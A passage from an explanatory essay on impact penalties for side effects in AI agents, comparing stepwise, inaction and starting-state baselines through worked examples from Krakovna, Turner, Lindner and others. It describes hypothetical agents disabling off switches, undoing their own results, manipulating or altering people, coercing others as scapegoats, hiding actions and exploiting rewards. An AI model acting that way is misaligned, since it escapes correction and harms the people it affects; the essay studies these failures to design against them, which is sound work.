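where ∅ is the no-op and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking the given action. The researchers divide this sum by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals after a no-op, so that the size of the numbers doesn't affect the result. They used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. To account for delayed effects, their planning agents also looked ahead to step 9, assuming no further actions.

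They then changed one design choice at a time, a procedure called an ablation. When they replaced the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline, the agent failed Offset by putting the vase back but still passed Interference by letting the pallet through. When they used the starting state instead, the agent passed Offset by keeping the vase but failed Interference by stopping the pallet. With the stepwise baseline, it passed both. Only the baseline changed, so it must have caused the difference. Discounted relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues ran with an inaction baseline, also failed Offset and passed Interference.

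Only the full method passed all five tests. A version that counted only losses passed four, including both Offset and Interference, but failed the fifth by disabling its off switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the method with the same two choices: the penalty compares each action with a designated baseline action, and it counts gains as well as losses.

According to the DeepMind Safety Research blog, the two groups implemented their ablations separately and got similar results, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world. A programming error therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern. The agreement is weaker evidence about other tasks, because Turner and colleagues took their vase world from Krakovna's group, and both groups tested offsetting only on a rescue.

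### Filtering out the sushi

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) replaced the penalty with an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state, and the reward is larger if the agent could reach it sooner. The simplest version has no baseline and creates a strong interference incentive.

The researchers demonstrate this in a world with two states. Applied to the sushi, the states are uneaten and eaten. The first becomes the second by default, and the agent can prevent the change. Let F₀ be the probability that the future task requires uneaten sushi, and F₁ the probability that it requires eaten sushi. The agent gains by interfering when

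F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁

With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to require eaten sushi as uneaten sushi, because keeping the sushi preserves both options. If the task turns out to require eaten sushi, the agent can let it be eaten then, with a delay of only one step.

To remove this incentive, the researchers added an imaginary second agent that follows the baseline policy from the start. The real agent earns the extra reward for a future task only if both agents could complete it. If they would need n and n′ steps, the reward in a predictable world is proportional to γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The second agent lets the person eat the sushi and can then never complete a task that requires uneaten sushi, so the real agent earns no extra reward for saving it.

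In the sushi world, the agent interfered on average once per run without the baseline policy and never with it. Calculating exactly how well the agent could do on future tasks takes too much computation in larger worlds, so the researchers also tried estimating it with a small neural network. Agents using this estimate interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without the baseline policy and 0.05 times with it, over 50 random seeds. In the four worlds that tested for side effects, they caused as many with the baseline policy as without it. This is unsurprising because nothing in those worlds seems to change unless the agent acts, which leaves the baseline policy with nothing to filter out.

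However, this version of the method reintroduces offsetting. The second agent follows the baseline policy from the start, as in the inaction baseline. In a predictable world, the extra reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that an agent rewarded once for taking the vase off the belt would have a reason to put it back.

### Does the starting-state baseline really avoid offsetting?

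The DeepMind Safety Research blog reports that penalties with the starting-state baseline do not encourage offsetting in its vase world. Turner and colleagues found the same in their own vase world. But in both, the task is to keep the vase as it was at the start, so the penalty and the task reward favor the same outcome.

Most tasks require the agent to change something. A kitchen robot might earn a single reward for washing a sink full of dirty dishes. Washing them moves the kitchen away from its starting state, and if the penalty continues for as long as the dishes are clean, the robot can gain by making them dirty again. The inaction baseline has the same effect, because the dishes would still be dirty if the robot had done nothing. The two baselines differ only when the world would have changed without the agent, as when a vase is heading for the end of a conveyor belt.

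Both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline can penalize an agent for curing a disease. Suppose 10 million people have the disease when the agent starts work, and the number would stay at 10 million without a cure. If the measure counts patients in millions, the cure produces a deviation of 10 from either baseline at every later step. Once the agent has collected its reward, it gains by letting the disease return, because that reduces the later penalties.

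The starting-state baseline would also cause interference. If a hospital elsewhere discovered a cure first, the number of patients would fall in the same way, and the agent would have a reason to suppress the cure. An inaction baseline would not give the agent this reason, because the discovery would also happen in the baseline.

The starting-state baseline does protect some results of a cure. The patients are alive when the agent starts, so a measure that records only whether each of them is alive favors keeping them alive, as with the vase. But their recovery and any children they later have are departures from the starting state, so a measure that includes these changes gives the agent a reason to counteract them.

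With a stepwise baseline, the agent loses reward when it releases the cure, and an inaction rollout can include the cure's predicted consequences in that penalty. Afterward the baseline contains the cure and the people it saved, so infecting them again would bring a new penalty. The baseline also comes to include effects that the designer would want the agent to reverse. If the agent opens a door on its way out of the house, the open door becomes part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to close it.

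## When should an agent undo its own effects?

The stepwise baseline keeps an agent from undoing its task because the effects of each action become part of the baseline one step later. Those effects include any delayed harm, so the agent then has no reason to prevent that harm, even when it easily could.

### Effects that arrive late

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Suppose the vase takes three steps to fall and the deviation measure depends only on whether it is whole. When the agent lets go, the vase is whole both in the actual world, where it is falling, and in the baseline, where the agent still holds it. Three steps later the vase breaks in both, because the baseline now replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing, and the agent had already dropped the vase. The deviation is zero at every step, so the agent never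 loses any reward.

Inaction rollouts detect this because the designer compares the prediction from the actual state with the prediction from the baseline state. Just after the agent lets go of the vase, the prediction from the actual state ends with a broken vase, while the prediction from the baseline state ends with a whole one. The agent therefore loses reward for the drop immediately.

Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. In the 2019 version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps:

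RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state reached from s after doing nothing for k steps, and V is whatever the measure records about a state. The deviation comes from the difference between the baseline's RV and the actual state's. Let V be 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken. If the vase breaks n steps after the action, RV is 1 for the baseline and 1 − γⁿ for the actual state, so the deviation is γⁿ. If γ is 0.99, the deviation is 0.98 for a vase that breaks after two steps and 0.37 for one that breaks after a hundred, so very late harm adds very little to the penalty.

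Measures based on the agent's options catch some delayed effects without a rollout. An agent that drops a vase from the tenth floor can't get it back, so it immediately loses access to every state with a whole vase. But if the agent puts the vase on a conveyor belt, it can still take the vase off again, so it has lost almost nothing yet. It then does nothing until the vase breaks. At each of those steps the baseline is also to do nothing, so the deviation stays at zero.

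Turner and colleagues analyze a similar case with an off switch. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it is running. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) on that goal, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ). The difference is only 1 because the agent is assumed to disable the switch on the second step. If disabling the switch immediately were compared with shutting down, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996. In their tests, the version without rollouts disabled the switch.

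### The open door

Rollouts make the agent lose reward for starting a harmful process, but they give it no reason to stop the process afterward. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to go from a house to a store. The agent opens the door and steps outside, leaving a vase in the house. If it then does nothing or walks straight to the store, wind comes through the open door and knocks the vase over. If it closes the door first, the vase survives, but the agent reaches the store a step later.

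With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the penalty develops as follows:

1. In the house, the agent opens the door. The rollout from the actual state ends with a broken vase. In the baseline, the agent stays inside with the door shut and the vase survives. The agent loses reward for the predicted breakage.
2. Outside, with the door open, the agent walks to the store. In the baseline it does nothing at this step, and the vase breaks anyway. The agent loses nothing more.
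3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase survives, but the agent doesn't get back the reward it lost in the first step.

The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing. The vase stays intact in that world, so the agent loses reward only if the vase breaks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward for reaching the store is 10, the effort of closing the door is 0.5, and β is 1. A deviation of 1 means that the vase is broken in one world and whole in the other, either now or later in the rollouts. The run ends when the agent reaches the store.

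| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Closes the door | 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5 | 10 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent closes the door only under the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline and a measure that counts only losses, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door, so leaving it open is better by 0.5 at any β. If the measure also counts gains, saving the vase counts as a deviation because the vase was about to break. The agent then loses another 1 for closing the door, and more at a higher β. When β is above 10, an agent with either stepwise penalty stays at home, even though it could go to the store without breaking anything.

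Krakovna and colleagues concluded that designers should use the inaction baseline to avoid delayed side effects reliably. The 2019 version of their previous paper had instead adopted the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Their argument for the change rests on reasoning about the door example, since none of the five small worlds in their 2020 experiments contains anything like the door.

### The red light

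Victoria Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, gives a more serious version in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). An agent is rewarded for driving along a straight road from point A to point B. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road.

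The rollout made at point A predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent loses reward when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. When it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default outcome, and the agent loses nothing more by driving on. Vika adds that the agent would probably lose reward for stopping. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never left point A, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

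A better deviation measure would not solve this. Suppose a death counts as a deviation of D. With a stepwise baseline that counts gains as well as losses, the agent loses βD for accelerating and another βD for stopping in time, because stopping prevents the default outcome. Giving more weight to human life therefore increases the penalty for saving the pedestrian.

In the comments under the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example shows a need for information about what different changes mean, since it is bad if the pedestrian dies but fine if a pigeon on the road flies away. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should assign more impact to the death. She expected measures based on options to do so, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. But she agreed that impact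 measures are unlikely to work entirely without the kind of information Armstrong described. Her approach works with the inaction baseline, where a larger deviation for the death gives the agent a stronger reason to brake.

A designer could also change the rollout, which assumes that the agent will do nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that under this assumption an agent may jump but can't plan its landing. They suggest that future work try other assumptions, such as the agent's current policy. If the rollout from the actual state follows that policy while the baseline still assumes inaction, an agent that is going to close the door loses nothing for opening it, and one that is going to leave it open loses 1. If the measure counts only losses, the agent now gets 9.5 for closing the door and 9 for leaving it open.

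This works only if the measure ignores gains. If it counts them, the agent still loses 1 for saving the vase, and closing the door gives 8.5. But ignoring gains also allowed agents to disable their off switches in the gridworld tests. Vika also mentions the practical obstacle that predicting the results of the agent's own policy takes a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

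### Which effects should the agent undo?

The agent should close the door it opened to get to the store, but it should not put the vase it rescued back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the cases by asking whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The draft from the open door has nothing to do with shopping, whereas saving the vase was the objective of the conveyor belt task.

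Lindner and colleagues draw a similar line between steps toward the task and consequences of completing it. Opening a door is a step, and it is desirable for the agent to close it afterwards. Taking a vase off the belt keeps it from breaking, and the agent should not undo that consequence, since it is often the reason for setting the task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, because the inaction baseline can encourage the agent to undo both kinds of effect and the stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo either.

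According to Vika, the starting-state baseline avoids this conflict. In these two examples, it does so only because both vases are whole at the start, and it still gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

Krakovna and her colleagues preferred to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward so that it protects the intended effects. Krakovna notes that standard learning methods work most easily when the reward depends only on the current state and the latest action, but the inaction baseline also depends on how long the agent has been running, because the world would keep changing even if the agent did nothing. She suggests either drawing one comparison state at random from the inaction rollout or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing.

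### One injection with two effects

A single action can have some effects that the agent should undo and others that it should keep. Suppose an agent earns a reward for clearing a patient's infection, and the only drug that works also damages the kidneys. The agent should repair the kidneys but not bring back the infection.

In this example, the measure tracks the infection and the state of the kidneys separately, and adds 1 for each that differs from the baseline, whether for better or worse. Under the inaction baseline, the patient would still be infected but have healthy kidneys, so after the injection the deviation is 2 at every step. Treating the kidneys reduces it to 1, and so does reinfecting the patient. The agent gains equally from both, and does both if neither takes much effort. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 2β for the injection and would lose another β for either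 later change, so it makes neither.

Recording a single score for the patient's health makes the problem worse. Suppose the infection lowers the score by 5 and the kidney damage lowers it by 2. The drug then leaves the patient 3 points above the inaction baseline. Repairing the kidneys would raise the difference to 5 and increase the penalty, so the agent has a reason to leave the damage alone.

The two wordings also disagree about this patient. Under Krakovna and colleagues' wording, the agent should repair the kidneys, since the damage is not part of the objective. Under Lindner and colleagues' wording, the agent would leave the damage alone, since it is a consequence of the act that completes the task. The first wording plainly gives the better answer here. But if the patient then goes back to work, the second wording would have the agent leave that effect alone too, while the first would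 do so only if the objective includes more than the task reward, which covers only the infection.

An effect of an intermediate step can also be worth keeping. If the agent has to repair the clinic's refrigerator to store the drug, the refrigerator can keep vaccines cold afterward. But the repair was only a step toward the task and not part of the objective, so under either wording the agent should break the refrigerator again when it finishes, which hardly anyone would want. So knowing why the agent caused an effect is not always enough to decide whether to keep it.

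The agent can fully reverse opening the door because, once it is outside, it no longer needs the door open. It can't reverse the injection without losing the cure, so it has to find a separate action that cancels only the harmful effect. If no such action exists, the designer has to decide whether the cure is worth the damage, and choosing a different baseline doesn't settle that question.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

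The red-light example also depends on what the no-op does in a moving car. Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, as Lindner and colleagues note, but not for a driver. This problem especially affects the stepwise baseline because it assumes inaction from every new state, including states where the car is moving fast.

Rollouts don't help much on a winding road. If the agent steers correctly now and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend instead of this one. Comparing the two rollouts after both crashes may therefore show little difference between good and bad steering.

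An expert could design a safer default by hand, but Lindner and colleagues caution that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider the choice of default an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for tasks that require continuous control, such as driving. In a comment on Vika's post, adamShimi suggested comparing the results of braking and of driving on with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Killing her would then count as a larger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but warned that it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off, because the agent is running in the present state and shutting down would count as a very large change.

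In the same discussion, Krakovna defended inaction by comparing it with never deploying the agent. If someone dies before the agent is deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This argument is convincing for an agent that has not yet started, but less so for one already driving a car, because other people may be relying on it to keep control.

A penalty can also make inaction attractive for reasons unrelated to safety. Lindner and colleagues describe environments so sensitive that any movement eventually changes the weather. Almost every action then leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight is small. But with a small weight, the agent may cause serious harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. The problem is worse for agents that predict consequences more accurately,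 since they foresee more of these differences.

### Paying to have fewer options

Some penalties also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Normally an agent has no reason to give up reward to restrict its later choices, because it can choose well when the time comes. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the inconsistency to measures that depend on the best the agent could do if it pursued some other goal. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both measures of this kind, unlike one that records only whether a vase is whole.

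Suppose a robot has to work at a bench three squares north of a red button, and it starts four squares east of the bench. Its penalty uses attainable utility, with pressing the button as the only auxiliary goal. That goal is worth 0.99ⁿ when the robot is n steps from the button. The robot does not plan to press it.

An inaction baseline compares the robot with one that stays seven steps from the button, where the goal is worth 0.932. At the bench the goal is worth 0.970, so the robot loses 0.038β at every step while it works. Suppose the robot can fit a lock to its wheels that prevents it from going south and takes four steps to remove. Pressing the button from the bench would then take seven steps, and the deviation would fall to zero. The lock wouldn't change the work the robot does at the bench, but for a hundred steps of work the robot would give up as much as 3.8β in reward to have it.

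Armstrong first made this criticism of the stepwise baseline, in a comment under Vika's post. The title of the post he linked there now faults the inaction and starting-state baselines instead. In the robot example, the stepwise baseline removes the reason to fit this lock, because the robot loses 0.038β once for approaching the bench and nothing for staying there. But if its job is to shuttle between the bench and its starting point, it loses 0.038β on every trip. Permanently giving up the ability to go south would reduce the goal's value from 0.932 to 0, for a single penalty of 0.932β. By the 25th trip, that would be less than the total penalty for shuttling.

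Armstrong concludes that updating the baseline at every step is not the cause. A stepwise penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's best possible actions is an ordinary reward function of the previous and current states, and an agent that maximizes it has no incentive to limit its later choices. But he adds that whether the robot is inconsistent depends on how the designer describes the world. The robot is inconsistent if the lock counts as a restriction on its actions, but technically consistent if the lock counts as part of its surroundings, since it has then merely moved into a state where trying to go south does nothing. Under either description, the robot fits the lock and lowers its penalty without changing the effects of its work.

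## What if the consequences come about through other people?

Unlike the breaking of a vase on a conveyor belt, most effects of a cure come about through people's decisions. Patients who recover go back to work, hospitals close wards, and families make plans they had given up on. Whether these decisions count as the agent's impact depends on the baseline.

### One hospital ward

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 50 for giving a hospital a cure for cancer. The cancer ward empties, and the managers close it after four months. Each time step is a month, the run ends 24 months after the handover, and β is 1. For simplicity, the deviation measure records only whether the ward is open.

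With an inaction baseline, the agent loses 20, because the ward is closed for the last 20 months and would have stayed open if the agent had done nothing. The penalty applies even though the managers made the decision. The agent can keep the full 50 if it persuades them to keep staffing an empty ward. A starting-state baseline has the same effect here, and it would also penalize the agent if the managers closed the ward for lack of money.

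With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent loses 1 when it hands over the cure. Only the agent is idle in the rollout, so the managers still react and close a ward. From the next month on, the hospital in the baseline has the cure and is going to close a ward. Talking the managers out of it would be a new deviation, and the agent would lose another 1. It finishes with 49 if it leaves them alone and 48 if it intervenes.

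### Keeping people to what they would have done

The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to make everyone behave as they would have if it had done nothing. In Yudkowsky's most extreme example on Arbital, an AI system that has to cure cancer with minimum impact alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received the task and then done nothing. He lists this example alongside that of the agent that keeps the death rate constant.

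It isn't obvious what the programmers would have done if the system had stayed inactive. In a 2018 discussion, Turner said they might well conclude that the design didn't work and try another one. He thought it very unlikely that everyone would just forget about the system, as people usually imagine. If he is right, the altered programmers would have to replace a system that had already cured cancer.

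In a milder case from the same discussion, an agent tasked with developing a cure might develop it and keep it secret, because telling people would lead them to cure many patients. Turner agreed that this could happen, although he expected less benign failures to be more likely. Krakovna pointed out that if the agent deflects an asteroid, the incentive extends to everything people do afterward, because all of it departs from the baseline, in which the asteroid hits and people do nothing more.

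### Turner's dilemma

Turner calls an agent clingy when it stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. The formal test for interference uses an agent with no task, which gives people nothing to react to, so it misses agents that are clingy only when people react to a completed task.

Turner's essay *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018) uses the example of a small forest fire in California to explain why an agent penalized for side effects might interfere with other people. The agent could light the fire, persuade someone to light it, incite someone by accident, set off a long chain of events that leads someone to light it, or cause it through a tiny disturbance that nobody could trace. People would blame the agent less in each successive case, but Turner suspects that this reflects their uncertainty about consequences. An agent that could predict everything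 would know in every case that the fire happens if it acts and not otherwise. If it has to avoid all such effects, it has a reason to control everyone who might light a fire.

Turner looked for a rule that would pick out only the effects for which the agent is responsible. He made some strong assumptions:

- People are players in a game who make a choice at each turn, and the agent can identify all of them.
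- There is a sensible way to work out what each player would have done in other circumstances.
- The agent predicts people and consequences perfectly.
- Someone has already found a good way to divide the world into objects and list the side effects.

He admitted that identifying every relevant player seemed hard to do reliably, and that he saw no way around it.

Write effects(π_H, π_M) for the set of immediate and long-term effects when a person follows policy π_H and the machine follows π_M. The simplest rule holds the machine responsible for

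effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, ∅)

where ∅ means that the machine does nothing throughout, and the minus sign removes any effect that would have happened anyway. This is the inaction baseline in another notation. It works when the machine makes a single choice, but over many turns it also holds the machine responsible whenever a person changes their mind because of something the machine did.

Turner then tried a comparison in which the machine does nothing but the person acts as if they had seen it act. This works only if earlier actions never affect what people can do later. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, where the person can break it, and the person does. In the comparison the vase never moved, so the person can't break it, and the breakage still counts against the machine.

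His final rule goes through the machine's plan one turn at a time. At each turn it finds the effects that result only if the machine acts, and keeps those that also occur in the real outcome. Without the second condition, a machine that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would count as responsible for a breakage that never happened, because the vase would have broken if the machine had stopped after the push. The number of simulations grows with the number of turns, not the number of people.

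If all the assumptions hold, the agent loses reward for its own effects but not for other people's. But it can avoid the penalty by getting people to cause the damage, through threats or more direct coercion. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) calls this scapegoating. It restates the dilemma that an agent has a reason to act through people unless it is also held responsible for what they do, in which case it has a reason to restrain them.

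Turner did not see this as a flaw in his formulas. He thought impact measures lie on a continuum, from the first rule, which makes the agent responsible for everything, to the last, which assumes that nobody can corrupt the people around the agent. He had no way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons unless he first judged which kinds of influence are acceptable. The same problem arises with a cure, where he would need to distinguish a doctor who prescribes it because the evidence is good from one who prescribes it because the agent made the evidence up.

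He became less hopeful that a concise solution exists, but he said only that the trade-off might be fundamental. He had worked on it briefly and thought he might well have missed a better formula. He left open the idea of using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among the players.

### Is the real trade with manipulation?

Krakovna replied in the comments that she liked the turn-by-turn comparison and suggested extending it from people to anything in the environment that reacts to the agent. She agreed that ignoring human reactions would encourage the agent to cause its effects through people, and thought this could be very bad. But she doubted that counting the reactions would make the agent restrain people, because restraining them is itself a large effect. The agent might instead learn from such a penalty not to influence people unduly.

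Krakovna proposed a different trade-off. The stepwise baseline probably prevents offsetting but fails to prevent manipulation, because people's responses become part of the baseline before they happen. The inaction baseline prevents manipulation but can cause offsetting. She wondered whether some combination of the two would avoid both problems. Turner answered that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

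Which of them is right depends on the deviation measure. In the hospital example, keeping the ward open isn't a deviation, because the ward is open in the baseline. Krakovna's objection works only if the measure also includes how the agent achieved this. Altering the programmers brings the world closer to the baseline if the measure includes only what they do, but it might be the largest deviation of all if the measure also includes the state of their brains.

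A comment on the later essay, which Turner posted as TurnTrout, describes an extreme hypothetical case in which a sub-agent kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as people would have by default. A measure that records only behavior would show nothing wrong. The commenter argued that Turner's method depends heavily on which auxiliary goals the designer includes.

The inaction baseline also has a loophole, which Yudkowsky credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing. Suppose two AI systems share a task, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each calculates that the outcome would be almost the same without it, so each assigns itself almost no impact, although together they change a great deal. A capable human team could take the place of the second system. Suppose an agent recruits researchers who would finish the cure without it. If the penalty starts a new comparison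 with each task, the agent's later work on the cure will count as having almost no impact. Krakovna's claim that this baseline prevents manipulation therefore holds only if the designer counts the recruitment too.

### Before people react, and after

Turner's later method uses the stepwise baseline, but he was still unsure how well it would deal with clinginess. A commenter replied by distinguishing *ex ante* clinginess, where the agent may prefer an action that leads people to change less, from *ex post* clinginess, where it may try to stop people from responding to something it has already done. The commenter argued that the stepwise baseline removes *ex post* clinginess, because people's responses are already in the baseline by the time the agent could suppress them.

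One of Turner's examples shows why. A person has to take out an off switch before pressing it, which gives the agent time to disable it. At first the agent doesn't expect the person to do this. Once it sees the person take out the switch, it becomes almost certain that it will be turned off, and it uses that expectation as the starting point for every later comparison. Disabling the switch would now change what the agent can achieve, so the agent would lose reward for doing it.

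The commenter thought the incentive before acting was desirable overall. If the rollout includes people's responses, the agent loses reward as soon as it manipulates someone, provided it predicts the result. This largely answers Krakovna's worry about the stepwise baseline. But a penalty that counts predicted reactions also gives the agent a reason to prevent those reactions in advance.

Turner accepted that a reasonable person could apply such a rule well, but he feared that an agent would constrain people's reactions beforehand as much as it could. The hospital example shows how an agent could do this without a penalty. Before it hands over the cure, the agent gets the managers to promise that they will never close the ward. There is no cure yet and nobody means to close anything, so the promise causes no deviation. Handing over the cure causes none either, because the ward now stays open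 whether or not the agent does so. The agent finishes with 50, compared with 49 if it had left the managers free to decide. This incentive of 1 is much smaller than the 20 under the inaction baseline, but it grows with every reaction that the measure records.

Offsetting has the same two forms. An agent could build a device that saves a vase and puts it back on the belt at a single press of a button, with no separate act of undoing. Turner also mentions a cure that kills the patient when the cancer would have. Some people had called this offsetting in advance, but he wasn't sure, because he doubted that anyone can cleanly separate the effects of one action. An agent that works through a series of tasks could start even earlier by influencing its programmers to give it tasks with less impact, as Yudkowsky notes.

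Turner proposes a remedy called intent verification, which adds a penalty for any action in a plan that doesn't make the agent's main goal easier to achieve than doing nothing would. The managers' promise does nothing to get the cure to the hospital, so it would bring this penalty.

Intent verification would not catch a single contract that both delivers the cure and forbids the closure. Turner recognized this problem for broadly described actions, such as going to the store and buying food. He suggested that in such cases the agent should consider only actions that it would also choose with no penalty, and stop when the plan has too much impact. Even then, some actions that restrain other people would pass because they help with the task. An agent might hide a drug trial from a regulator who could halt it, and an agent with no penalty would have the same reason to do so. Turner expected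 intent verification to work, but offered this as a conjecture.

A penalty that counts people's reactions in advance can also leave an agent unable to act. Another commenter on the essay worried that nearly every action makes people slightly more likely to turn the agent off, and that the penalty for this might rule out anything useful. Turner saw part of this effect as a benefit, because the agent would avoid doing things that people might disapprove of. He added that it would still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. This gives the agent a reason to hide what it does, and Turner lists concealment among the ways an agent could game his penalty.

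### When the reaction is the purpose

Some tasks aim to change what people do. Suppose a health ministry asks an agent to get more parents to vaccinate their children. Discouraging those parents afterward would defeat the purpose, so the stepwise baseline is better here than the inaction baseline.

However, some reactions call for a response. If the campaign sets off a false rumor that clinics are about to close, the ministry would want the agent to correct it. Under the stepwise baseline, the rumor soon becomes part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to correct it. Suppressing a reaction is acceptable when the ministry doesn't want the reaction and the agent uses means that the people concerned would accept, such as telling them the truth.

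Avoiding an action because of how people will react is more often acceptable, but it depends on what the task reward covers. Say the agent earns 1 for every thousand families who vaccinate and loses β for every thousand families who change their behavior in any way. Sending reminders would persuade 10,000 families to vaccinate. A frightening advertisement would persuade the same number but also make another 5,000 families stop using swimming pools. With β at 0.5, the reminders would earn the agent 10 − 5 = 5 and the advertisement 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the agent sends the reminders, as the ministry would wish.

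With β above 1, the agent runs neither campaign. If the ministry gives a fixed reward for sending letters, whatever their effect, the agent does best at any positive β by sending letters that nobody acts on, because they change nothing and so incur no penalty. Worse, an agent that got clinics to cap their vaccination appointments before its letters went out would also collect the full reward, and parents who wanted to respond would be unable to.

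The ministry could reward the agent directly for vaccinations and keep β low, but the agent would still be penalized as much when a family vaccinates as when a family gives up swimming. Both families changed their behavior because of the agent, and no choice of baseline would make the penalties different.

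## Can the task reward protect the intended effects?

Krakovna addresses offsetting by keeping the inaction baseline and changing when the agent earns its task reward. In the original vase example, the agent earns 50 once, whatever happens to the vase afterward. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues suggested a state-based reward, which the agent receives at every step while the task remains done, such as 1 for each step with an intact vase and 0 otherwise. An agent that puts the vase back then loses reward, but it can still gain by undoing other effects, for example by closing the door it left open on the way to the store.

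A task reward can't be expected to cover everything an agent should not do, which is why designers add a penalty for side effects. But the effects that make up the task are part of what the agent should do, and the designer has to specify that anyway. Krakovna compares using the task reward to protect these effects with the way it already makes up for penalties on changes the task requires. On the AXRP podcast, she said that preventing bad offsetting could be seen as the job of the reward function rather than the impact measure.

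In the first version of the vase world, Krakovna said, the agent could exploit the one-time reward for taking the vase off the belt by putting it back and taking it off again, collecting the reward each time. She fixed this by making a returned vase travel ahead of the agent, which can never catch up with it. She called the fix a hack and took the problem as a sign that the reward was badly designed. A state-based reward removes the loophole because the agent earns nothing extra for rescuing the vase twice.

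### How large must the reward be?

Suppose the vase breaks at step 6 if the agent does nothing and at step 9 if the agent rescues it and puts it back. The run lasts 20 steps, β is 1, and the deviation measure records only whether the vase is whole. If the reward of 50 is spread evenly over the run, the agent earns 2.5 for each step on which the vase is whole.

| What the agent does | 50 once, for the rescue | 2.5 per step while the vase is whole |
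|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and keeps it | 50 − 15 = 35 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 50 − 3 = 47 | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 12.5 |

Write ρ for the reward per step. Keeping the vase instead of returning it leaves it whole for 12 more steps, and on each of them the agent gains ρ and loses β. Keeping it is therefore better whenever ρ is greater than β. More generally, the agent leaves its result in place when

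ρ > β · d

where d is the deviation that undoing the result would remove. The length of the run has dropped out, since the reward and the penalty now last equally long. With a one-time reward, a longer run only made undoing more attractive.

The necessary reward can be small. If the agent would need five steps to break the rescued vase, relative reachability with a discount of 0.99 gives a deviation of at most about 0.05, so a reward of 0.05β per step would be enough.

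A state-based reward also makes offsetting easier to notice. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight using a rule that requires only that the agent complete its task. An agent that rescues the vase for a single reward and then breaks it would pass that check, but it would fail under a state-based reward. Their experiments rewarded agents for reaching goals and didn't test state-based rewards, and the case for them is theoretical.

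The designer also has to describe the right state. Krakovna and colleagues offer "vase off the belt" as an alternative to "vase intact", and either works in their small environment, where vases break only at the end of the belt. In an environment where vases can also break in other ways, an agent rewarded for keeping the vase off the belt could smash it on the floor. That would match the baseline, in which the vase breaks, and the agent would go on collecting the reward.

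### Three objections

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy and conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. One objection is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task.

Consider again the drug that clears an infection but damages the kidneys, where each change adds 1 to the deviation. Suppose nobody can repair the kidneys, and the agent receives a reward of ρ for each day the patient is free of infection. Giving the drug then yields a net ρ − 2β a day. If ρ is between β and 2β, the agent won't undo a cure, but it won't give this drug either. If ρ is above 2β, it gives the drug. A designer who thinks the cure isn't worth the damage could set ρ between β and 2β, but the range shrinks when the harm is small compared with the intended effect. If a cure changes the measure by 10 and its side effects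 change it by 0.001, the range runs from 10β to 10.001β. Nobody could predict the deviation that precisely, and adding any sensible margin for error to ρ would lead the agent to cause the harm.

If a second drug works just as fast without damaging the kidneys, the agent will still prefer it, however large ρ is. If the safe drug is slower, the agent may choose the harmful one. Suppose the safe drug takes three days longer and the harmful one damages the kidneys for 30 days. The agent chooses the harmful drug when 3(ρ − β) is more than 30β, that is, when ρ is more than 11β. A one-time reward without discounting would not give the agent this reason to choose the faster drug.

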